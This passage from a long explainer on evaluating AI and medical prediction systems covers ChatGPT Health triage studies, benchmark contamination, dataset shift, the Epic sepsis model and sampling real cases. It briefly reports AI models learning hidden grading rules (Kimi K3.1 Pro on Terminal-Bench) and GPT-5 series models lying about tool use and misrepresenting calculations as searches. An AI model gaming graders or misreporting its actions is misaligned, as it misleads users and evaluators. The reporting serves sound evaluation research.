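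Clustering also weakens one of the study's findings about suicide risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote seven scenarios about patients with suicidal thoughts and recorded whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner for a crisis line. For 12 of the 14 vignettes, the banner appeared in all 16 variants or in none. The researchers concluded that it appeared more reliably for patients who had not identified a method than for those who had. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the supplement reports the banner in 23 of 96 responses without a method and 16 of 96 with one. But three scenarios per group are too few to establish a pattern, and the banner appeared in only one scenario in each group.

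The same test provides much stronger evidence of a narrower failure. In one vignette, the banner appeared in all 16 variants, but in none of them after the researchers added normal laboratory results.

### The reviewers, the authors and OpenAI

In the peer review file, which the journal published with the study, one of the three anonymous reviewers questioned whether four vignettes could support the main claim about emergencies. As part of their reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the textbook emergencies on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the model in between. The reviewer then observed that the system seemed to do better on emergencies than the paper had first suggested. The same reviewer objected that the researchers hadn't really tested the system 960 times if most variations made no difference to the answer. The researchers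 agreed, and added that nobody had tested whether the failure extends to other acute conditions.

Another reviewer doubted that emergencies are a main use of the product and thought that clinicians' tidy prose didn't represent well what patients write. The editors asked for data on actual use, but Ramaswamy and colleagues had none. They reframed the paper as a stress test and dropped a broader title about under-triage in consumer AI.

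They defend the design mainly by arguing that a missed emergency can kill, even though emergencies may be a small share of questions, and that even rare failures cause harm at large scale. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI had reported that about 40 million people a day were using the tool. These are good reasons to test emergencies, whether the true failure rate is 52% or 5%. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that testers need to learn where such tools fail so that developers can add safeguards.

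The vignettes may also make the system look better than it is, because real patients leave things out. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford that gives this some support. Participants received medical scenarios and consulted chatbots about them, and only 43% made the right decision about what to do next. But the 52% under-triage rate is not necessarily a minimum. ChatGPT Health under-triaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses when it had the laboratory results and in none when it had only the symptoms, so less information went with better advice in that case. The rate also depends on which emergencies people bring.

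OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson told Gizmodo that in real use, follow-up questions from the user or the chatbot can change the assessment of risk. The company also told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model. The point about follow-up questions is fair, because the study's prompt told the system to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask something first. Whether a conversation would have corrected the triage of the asthma patient is unknown. In Bean's experiment, participants did converse with the chatbots, and most still chose wrongly.

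### A replication with four answer formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the result came from requiring the model to answer with a letter. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

Their first study used 17 new scenarios written by language models under a physician's direction. Five models scored 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% when they received a patient-style message and could answer freely. The difference was larger in the asthma case. Given identical content, three of the models recommended emergency care in 0 to 6 of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when they replied in prose. The other two models, both Claude, were right every time in both formats. An earlier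 version of the paper, which contained only this study, argued that natural interaction restores the models' performance.

The second study reversed the overall result, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that their earlier claim doesn't hold in general. They tested six models on the 60 original vignettes, using one of the 16 variants of each, and kept the clinical facts the same in every format. With the exact original prompt, accuracy was 81.8%. It fell to 78.7% when the vignettes were rewritten in a patient's words and the models could reply freely, but rose to 84.4% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a letter. Removing only the answer instructions from the original prompt made little difference.

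These gaps are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than the p-values of about 0.02 suggest. Each of the main formats has 720 responses but only 60 vignettes, and the tests did not account for models answering the same vignettes or for each scenario having paired versions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan an analysis that accounts for both.

The format made a much larger difference on the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many responses recommended the emergency department. Two language models graded the free replies, and a range means their grades differed.

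| | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, free reply | Patient's words, free reply | Patient's words, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, test results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, test results | 12 of 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
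| **Under-triage rate** | **17%** | **35%** | **50%** | **21%** |

The cases are the same in every column, so case selection can't explain the range from 17% to 50%. Part of it comes from grading. Free replies typically told the ketoacidosis patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high, and the graders had to turn this advice into one letter. For six such replies to the original wording, one grader counted a single emergency recommendation and the other counted five. The rest of the range could reflect changes in the advice itself, because the models produced a new answer for each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of grading from changes in the advice.

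Reading down a column shows the effect of the case with the format held fixed. With the original prompt, all eight failures came from the symptoms-only asthma vignette. The under-triage rate would have been 0% without that vignette and 67% with only that vignette.

The choice of cases also determines how much the format can matter. Ketoacidosis with test results led to an emergency recommendation in every format, as did the ketoacidosis case in the first study, a far sicker patient who had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting. The milder, symptoms-only patient is close to the boundary between two levels of urgency, where a change of wording or grader can change the answer. Format changed accuracy on all 60 vignettes by less than six percentage points but changed the emergency rate by 33 points, because that rate depends on a few cases near the boundary.

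Doctors may disagree about how urgently the asthma patient needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay. The physician who checked the grading for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought that seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate for the symptoms-only version. That is one physician's opinion against three, and each physician co-wrote the paper in which their judgment was used. If both levels of urgency had been acceptable for the two asthma vignettes, they would have counted as edge cases, and the original headline figure would have been 5 of 32, or 16%.

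Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in the variant they used, and they treat that 25% as the proper comparison for their own rates. The 25% is partly due to luck, because their variant was the only one of the 16 in which ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for the symptoms-only asthma vignette. In at least 12 of the other 15 variants, it under-triaged two or more of the four vignettes.

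A later test of respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses (8%). Both the model and the cases had changed, so the drop from 52% to 8% does not measure progress. Running the newer model on the original asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, with the original prompt, would show whether it still makes the same mistakes.

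## Choosing cases by date, and dataset shift after the test

Other researchers have already reused the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, so the vignettes and their correct answers may be in newer models' training data. This presence of test items in training data is called *contamination*, and a contaminated model may recite an answer that it couldn't have worked out. To prevent this, many test builders select cases by date, keeping only those that appeared after the model's *training cut-off*, the point at which its training data ends. The filter removes memorised cases, but it also changes the mix of cases in the test.

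### Recited test questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four base models, which have been through the main stage of training but are not yet chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test set with their correct answers, and in one programming problem it reproduced a typo from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question and answer matched the original.

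The researchers then rescored the models with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The table shows three of ERNIE's results, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| | Reported score | Items recited | Score with recited items marked wrong | Score on the other items |
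|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 100% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 98.6% | 85.4% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.2% | 80.1% | 17.2% | 86–87% |

Marking recited items wrong may underestimate a model, since it might also be able to work out the solutions it can recite. ERNIE did almost as well on the items it didn't recite, but it may have memorised those too without reproducing them word for word. The experiment is strong evidence that ERNIE's training data included the tests, but it gives little indication of how much they raised its scores.

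Models can also learn the grading rules. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without specified vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. An automatic judge found hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

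Contamination changes a ranking only if some models benefit more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Those models are from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 era, and ERNIE's fall from first to last suggests the result may not hold for every newer model.

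Forecasting tests are especially prone to uneven contamination, since a model with a later cut-off has read about more of the outcomes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 questions and again on 94 whose outcomes none of the models could have seen. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.532. Contamination may not explain all of the difference, though, because 46 of the 94 questions were new and rankings based on so few questions are noisy.

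### What else changes with the date

A date filter can discard most of the data. LiveCodeBench contains 1,055 programming problems, each dated by the contest it came from. *CurveShift* (2026) had results for 66 models on these problems, but only about 15% of the results involved a problem newer than the model. Filtering also left each model with its own set of recent problems, so differences between models partly reflected changes in the problems over time. *CurveShift* therefore treats its filtered figure as a robustness check and does not claim that it corrects for contamination.

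In medicine, recent cases can also require knowledge that didn't exist when the developer trained the model. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online forums where doctors answer questions. Of the 38 models tested on its 2,756 cases, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cut-off than on the full set. The largest drop was about four points, but the full set includes the newer cases, so the gap between old and new cases is wider.

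To find out why scores fell, Yan and colleagues took cases from January 2026 and let the models look up medical literature. Four of the six models they tried show the range of results:

| | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.4% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

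Yan and colleagues conclude that the models lacked knowledge rather than reasoning ability. Access to the literature recovered all of Qwen's loss but only about a seventh of GPT-5.2's. Yan and colleagues don't report how much it would have helped on older cases. If it raises scores by the same amount there, the improvement doesn't explain why the newer cases were harder. The January cases may also have come from a different mix of specialties.

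The quality of the reference answers can also vary with a case's date. LiveMedBench bases its scoring on doctors' forum replies and discards a case if a language model finds that published evidence contradicts any of the advice. When medical practice changes, forum advice may reflect the change before the literature does. The filter could then remove recent cases in which the doctor correctly departed from outdated evidence.

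In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a similar test from published case reports. GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of older cases right, but its score was nearly ten percentage points lower on cases published after its cut-off. They attribute the drop to both contamination and outdated knowledge, without estimating the share of each. Journals also choose which cases to publish, and their choices may change from year to year.

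Test sets with different dates can differ in other ways too, which test builders sometimes overlook. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) compares school exam questions from June 2025 and March 2026, sampled in the same proportions by subject and by use of images, and describes this as controlling for everything except release time. But this sampling doesn't control for difficulty, which can vary a great deal between two physics papers with the same number of diagrams.

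In mathematics, models have improved so fast that test builders have had to use new kinds of problems as well as more recent ones. MathArena, run from ETH Zurich, began in 2025 by testing models on new competitions as they came out. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models had nearly mastered those competitions within a year, and that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. MathArena now includes research questions and computer-checked proofs. These additions keep the test informative, but raw scores from 2025 and 2026 don't measure the same thing.

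### Separating memory from a changed mix

The usual check for contamination compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, made a similar comparison where contamination was impossible. They gave five leading models forecasting questions about events decided after the models' cut-offs, and split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half. A model's training data contains more information about the world near its cut-off than about the world a year later, so its forecasts get worse even if it has memorised nothing.

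Let g be the time from the cut-off to the date on which a question was decided, with negative values before the cut-off. Let m(g) be the model's average error, m₀(g) the error it would make without leaked answers, and L(g) the reduction due to leakage. Then

m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g)

For cases dated after the cut-off, L is zero and the tester observes m₀ directly. For earlier cases, the tester observes only m₀ − L, and many combinations of m₀ and L give the same difference. Zhang and Stadie prove that adding more questions can't resolve this, so the tester needs outside information.

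A sudden jump in a model's error at its training cut-off suggests leakage, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while leaked answers stop at the cut-off. On LiveCodeBench, Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o at its October 2023 cut-off and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cut-off, both relative to models with cut-offs in 2025. Neither model showed a significant jump at the other's cut-off. If the problems had become harder in October 2023, Claude should also have done worse from then on.

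They also tested newer models on forecasting questions and found one such jump, for GPT-5.5 at its cut-off in December 2025. Only 60 of the 399 questions behind that estimate fell before the cut-off. A jump also measures leakage only around the cut-off. Leakage may be small there even if the model has memorised older material, because people have had little time to write online about the latest events.

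A second model can serve as a control. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems from before its cut-off and 58% of later ones, a fall of 12 points. A control model that has seen none of these problems solves 60% and 54%. The control's fall of 6 points estimates how much harder the later problems are, and the other 6 points of the first model's fall are attributed to contamination. This works only if harder problems lower both scores by the same amount. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5 as a closely matched control, they found no significant contamination in any of the five models they tested this way. For the main model, replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo produced an apparent contamination effect.

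They checked their methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes of events from one copy's documents. The gap in forecasting error between the copies grew steadily with the number of documents per question, and their test for a jump found the leak at the right date.

Even a partial leak can greatly improve a forecasting score. Suppose a model would have given an event a 50% chance, but a partly memorized report raises that to 75%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, a reduction of three quarters. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the true outcome removes a fraction 1 − (1 − w)² of its squared error.

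Rewording the questions is another way to tell whether models do worse on later problems because those problems are harder or because the models memorised earlier ones. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on original problems published after their training cut-offs, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten ones. If the later problems were harder, their rewritten versions should have been harder too, so the models had probably memorised the original wording of the earlier problems.

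The same study shows that a steady score does not prove that a test is uncontaminated. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers, and eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on papers published after their cut-offs. When the researchers blanked out words in the papers' abstracts, scores mostly fell after the cut-off. The researchers suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. A language model also wrote LiveClin's questions, yet GPT-5's score fell on that test. By analogy, outdated knowledge or a changed mix of cases may explain more of that fall than memorised text, though nobody has tested this.

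Rewording can itself make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the right ending for a passage, Xiao and Cheng found that rewording lowered scores by about 21 points even for uncontaminated models. They therefore subtract an uncontaminated model's drop from each tested model's drop. Their method does not detect a model that has trained on the reworded questions.

Human results can also show whether one year's questions are harder than another's. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME competition, using human scores to estimate the 2024 result that should correspond to each 2025 result. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than this predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. The method assumes that the contestants were equally able in both years. New questions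 can also resemble older ones. *MathArena* found 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 online in similar form, though most were easy and had little effect on the results.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

Even a clean test describes a mix of cases that may change after the test. *Dataset shift* is any difference between the distribution of cases and correct answers in the test and the distribution in use. Let x be a case as the system sees it, such as a scan or a message, and y the correct answer. The probability of meeting a particular combination can be written in two ways:

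P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

The three standard kinds of shift each change one part of this formula.

| | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y\|x), the right answer for a given input |
| Label shift | P(y), the share of each answer | P(x\|y), what cases with a given answer look like |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x), the right answer for a given input | P(x), in the simplest case |

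A skin cancer system undergoes *covariate shift* if developers test it on middle-aged patients and doctors then use it mainly on older ones. The patients now include more 75-year-olds, but a mole that looks a given way on a 75-year-old is as likely to be cancer as before.

In addition to everyday questions about Taiwan, Huang and colleagues collected 253,674 questions from its national examinations. The language model Qwen3.8-27B answered 82.2% of the examination questions correctly, but its score fell to 80.1% when they weighted the 148 subjects about equally. The model and answer key hadn't changed, but medicine, where it scores up to 98%, counted for less, and law, where it scores as low as 43%, counted for more.

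*Label shift* is a change in how common each class is, while the cases within each class stay the same. Flu causes the same symptoms in summer and winter, but in winter more of the people who cough have flu. A filter for harmful chatbot requests undergoes label shift if its developers test it on a set in which half the requests are harmful, then use it where one in a thousand is.

In *concept shift*, the correct answer to the same input changes. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, so a patient with a reading of 135 then had the condition, even though the reading was the same. Similarly, a new guideline can change the correct answer when a user asks a chatbot about first-line treatment. A test with the old answer key would then penalise a model that follows the new guideline.

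A tester can correct for covariate shift with unlabelled data by estimating the new mix of inputs from actual use and reweighting the old test cases to match, as long as the old test includes every stratum. Label shift can also be corrected without new labels, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, a condition that the spectrum effect violates. Concept shift can't be corrected this way because the inputs look the same before and after the change, so the tester needs new labels to detect it.

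### A 90% test at two prevalences

Label shift changes how often a positive result is correct, as the figures for the skin cancer clinic showed, but it can leave the overall error rate unchanged. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Developers try it on 10,000 people, half of whom have the disease, and doctors then use it on 10,000 people, 1% of whom have it.

| | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
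|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Healthy people flagged | 500 | 990 |
| **Chance that a positive result is right** | **90%** | **8%** |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 90% | 99.9% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |

The overall error rate alone would not show the change. At 1% prevalence, the test would need a specificity of 99.1%, with the same sensitivity, for half of its positive results to be correct.

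The share of positive results reveals the new prevalence. If that share is q, then

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At 1% prevalence, the test flags 10.8% of people, and the formula gives (0.108 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 1%. But when the disease is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly change the estimate. If the true specificity were 89%, the test would flag 11.8%, and a tester who still assumed 90% would estimate a prevalence of 2.2%.

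Unlabelled data also can't show which kind of shift has happened. Suppose the share of positive results rises from 10.8% to 18%. The cause could be an outbreak that has raised prevalence to 10%, in which case half of the positive results are now right. But the test could also be failing, with prevalence still at 1% and specificity down to 83%, in which case only 5% are right. Someone has to check a sample of the flagged patients to find out which it is.

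### Good ranking with a bad threshold

Many medical systems give each patient a risk score and sound an alarm when it passes a fixed threshold. Developers usually summarise such a system by its AUC. As Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 1 to every score doesn't change it.

Suppose that at one hospital, healthy patients' scores average 0 and sick patients' scores average 2, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm threshold of 1 gives sensitivity and specificity of 84% each, and the AUC is 0.92. A second hospital's laboratory equipment reads slightly differently, which raises everyone's score by 1.

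| | First hospital | Second hospital, same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 98% |
| Specificity | 84% | 50% |

The system still ranks patients as well as before, but it now raises an alarm for half of the healthy ones. If the equipment had lowered the scores by 1 instead, the system would have missed half of the sick patients, and its AUC would still have been 0.92.

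Researchers can miss this failure if they choose the best threshold separately for each hospital. In the example, they would pick 2 at the second hospital and again report 84% for both measures. But a hospital that has just installed the system wouldn't yet know to use 2. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing the AUC with measures of how sensitivity and specificity drift between datasets when the threshold stays fixed.

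### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, offered its customers a model that calculates a sepsis risk score at regular intervals. The company developed the model using records from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any large independent test.

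*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined the scores that Epic's sepsis model gave for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays (about 7%). Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan the AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

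Changing the threshold couldn't have fixed this, because the model ranked patients poorly too. The study also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the gap in AUC reflects both a change in patients and a change in what counted as a correct answer.

A second study from 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, shows how the number of alerts from a fixed threshold can change when the patients change. In the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 admission, the number of patients fell by 35% compared with the three weeks before, yet daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The study didn't count sepsis cases, and the remaining patients were probably sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

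In 2022, Epic revised the model, changed the definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training can adapt the score to a hospital's patients and equipment, but if either changes later, the threshold may be wrong again.

In 2024 another Michigan team showed that the result also depends on which part of a hospital stay the test covers. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* covered about 77,000 patients. The original model had an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers used scores from the entire stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test when sepsis is suspected, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. The model apparently drew much of its information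 from what doctors had already noticed and done, so it did worst when a warning would have been most useful.

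## Sampling cases from real use

Selecting cases by severity, referral, difficulty or date makes the mix of test cases differ from the mix in deployment. Testers can avoid much of this difference by taking cases directly from real use, under a rule that gives no one a choice over which cases to include. Clinical researchers have two standard ways of doing this.

### Consecutive and random samples

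In *consecutive enrolment*, researchers include every eligible patient who arrives during a set period. They can't skip a confusing patient or add a textbook one, so the sample includes the borderline cases and look-alikes that case-control studies tend to leave out. They can also use the log of arrivals to count how many people dropped out. However, a short period may not represent the whole year. A clinic that sees 3,650 patients with coughs a year would fill a sample of 365 in about five weeks, and if those weeks fall in January, the sample will contain too much flu.

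In *random sampling from a defined list*, researchers list every eligible case and use random numbers to choose which ones to test. The 365 patients would then come from the whole year, and because each had a known chance of inclusion, the researchers can calculate a margin of error. Researchers test many AI systems by re-analysing stored images or specimens, and Biesheuvel and colleagues recommend sampling from a complete list for this kind of study.

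A random sample leaves out any case missing from the list it is drawn from. *Clinical Decision-Making of Artificial Intelligence vs Medical Professionals in Patients With Syncope* describes a random sample of patients who had fainted, but the list contained only patients whom a family doctor had referred to a specialist unit and who had follow-up data and an available referral letter.

Many studies select cases neither consecutively nor at random. *Diagnostic accuracy of OCTA and OCT for myopic choroidal neovascularisation*, a review of eye scans for abnormal blood vessels in short-sighted people, found that two of its five studies had enrolled consecutive patients. It cites a review of glaucoma scans in which 8 of 30 studies reported consecutive or random selection.

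### Language models on real patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 on randomly chosen emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model read each patient's record as it stood at three points and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two physicians did the same, and two others graded all the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close, across 76 patients.

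| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

With 76 patients, the 67.1% has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 77%.

In the same paper, o1-preview, an early version of the model, named the diagnosis or something very close in 88.6% of 70 published puzzle cases. The score was higher even though the diseases were rarer. A likely reason is that a published case includes a full history and test results, while a nurse's first note is short. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the model version.

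*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers picked 80 cases at random from a two-week period, but only from patients admitted to general medicine or intensive care. At the nurse's first assessment, nobody knows who will be admitted, so a hospital using the model at that point would use it on everyone. The sample excludes patients whom doctors sent home, including any they should have admitted. The 67.1% therefore doesn't apply to everyone who walks in, and the figure for all patients could be higher or lower.

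In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) enrolled consecutive patients from an emergency intensive care unit in Shenzhen, China. They screened 199 over a year and kept 184. Their criteria excluded people who died or left within 24 hours, records with serious gaps, and cases on which specialists couldn't agree. GPT-5.1's first-choice diagnosis was right for 109 of the 184 patients (59.2%). The best model, which was built for critical care, was right for 64.1%.

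Some of the excluded patients may have been among the hardest cases, but there were only 15. The screening log makes it possible to calculate how much including them could have changed the result. GPT-5.1's accuracy would have been 54.8% if it had been wrong about all 15 and 62.3% if it had been right about all of them.

When an analysis leaves out most patients, its results reveal little about accuracy across all of them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients before they see a doctor. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 98 patients ended up in the analysis. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one for 88 of them (90%). Across all 1,452 visits, the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 99%, depending on how often AMIE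 would have listed the final diagnosis in the visits left out.

The participants were volunteers who received $25, later $50. They needed to speak English, have a single complaint and use a computer instead of a phone. The researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. At least 51% of participants were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. Two patients had to stop partway because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health problem that the clinic's record of their complaint didn't show. In open use, such patients would keep talking to the chatbot.

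Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety. By the formula for tests without failures, 100 completed conversations without a stop still allow for a rate of up to 3% that would need one, and this limit applies only to patients like these. AMIE's 90% score may also be somewhat too high, because the doctors received its list of diagnoses before the visit. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the diagnoses the researchers used to grade it.

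*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that lost far fewer people to refusal. The trial considered every patient of the participating clinicians, some of whom received advice from GPT-4o as they typed their notes. Of 17,626 patients screened, 6,713 were ineligible, for example because they needed emergency care or had come for a vaccination. Only 322 of the other 10,913 declined. Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

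An earlier study in the same clinic network had more favourable results. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without a similar tool and had physicians look for errors in them. They estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year. Both studies used ordinary visits, so much of the difference in results probably comes from what they counted. Preventing an error may not change the outcome for a patient who would have recovered anyway.

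Even a trial with ordinary patients can contain a selected sample. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of AI advice, all from consultations in which the AI had raised its most serious alert, and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That rate describes advice from those consultations, not the AI's advice in general.

### Replaying past conversations

A chatbot company already has a list of cases in its logs. The difficulty is that an unreleased model has no users yet. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replay conversations that people had with the previous model. They call the method *deployment simulation*, and it has five steps:

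1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies that break them. If graders flag 73 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 36.5 per 100,000.
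5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

When every eligible message has the same chance of being sampled, someone who sends 200 messages a week counts 100 times as much as someone who sends two. This weighting is right for measuring how often replies fail, but not for measuring what share of users encounter a failure.

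Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tool use, using GPT-5 as the grader.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Each of the 13 is one category of disallowed content at one of three releases, so the same category can appear more than once. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts predicted no change because no model ever failed the test. Extremism is also so rare in real traffic that its largest change, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, comes from a handful of flagged replies. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging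 prompts in 7. Across all 27 combinations of category and release, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16. The simulation still does better on both counts, but by a smaller margin than 92% to 54%.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI, and some errors were about ten times larger. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

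| | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, even though the rate more than tripled. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the real rate was 21 times higher than forecast.

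An even simpler forecast is that no category's rate will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before release which categories those will be, and the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all of them. In the other nine categories, the simulation was more accurate in only three.

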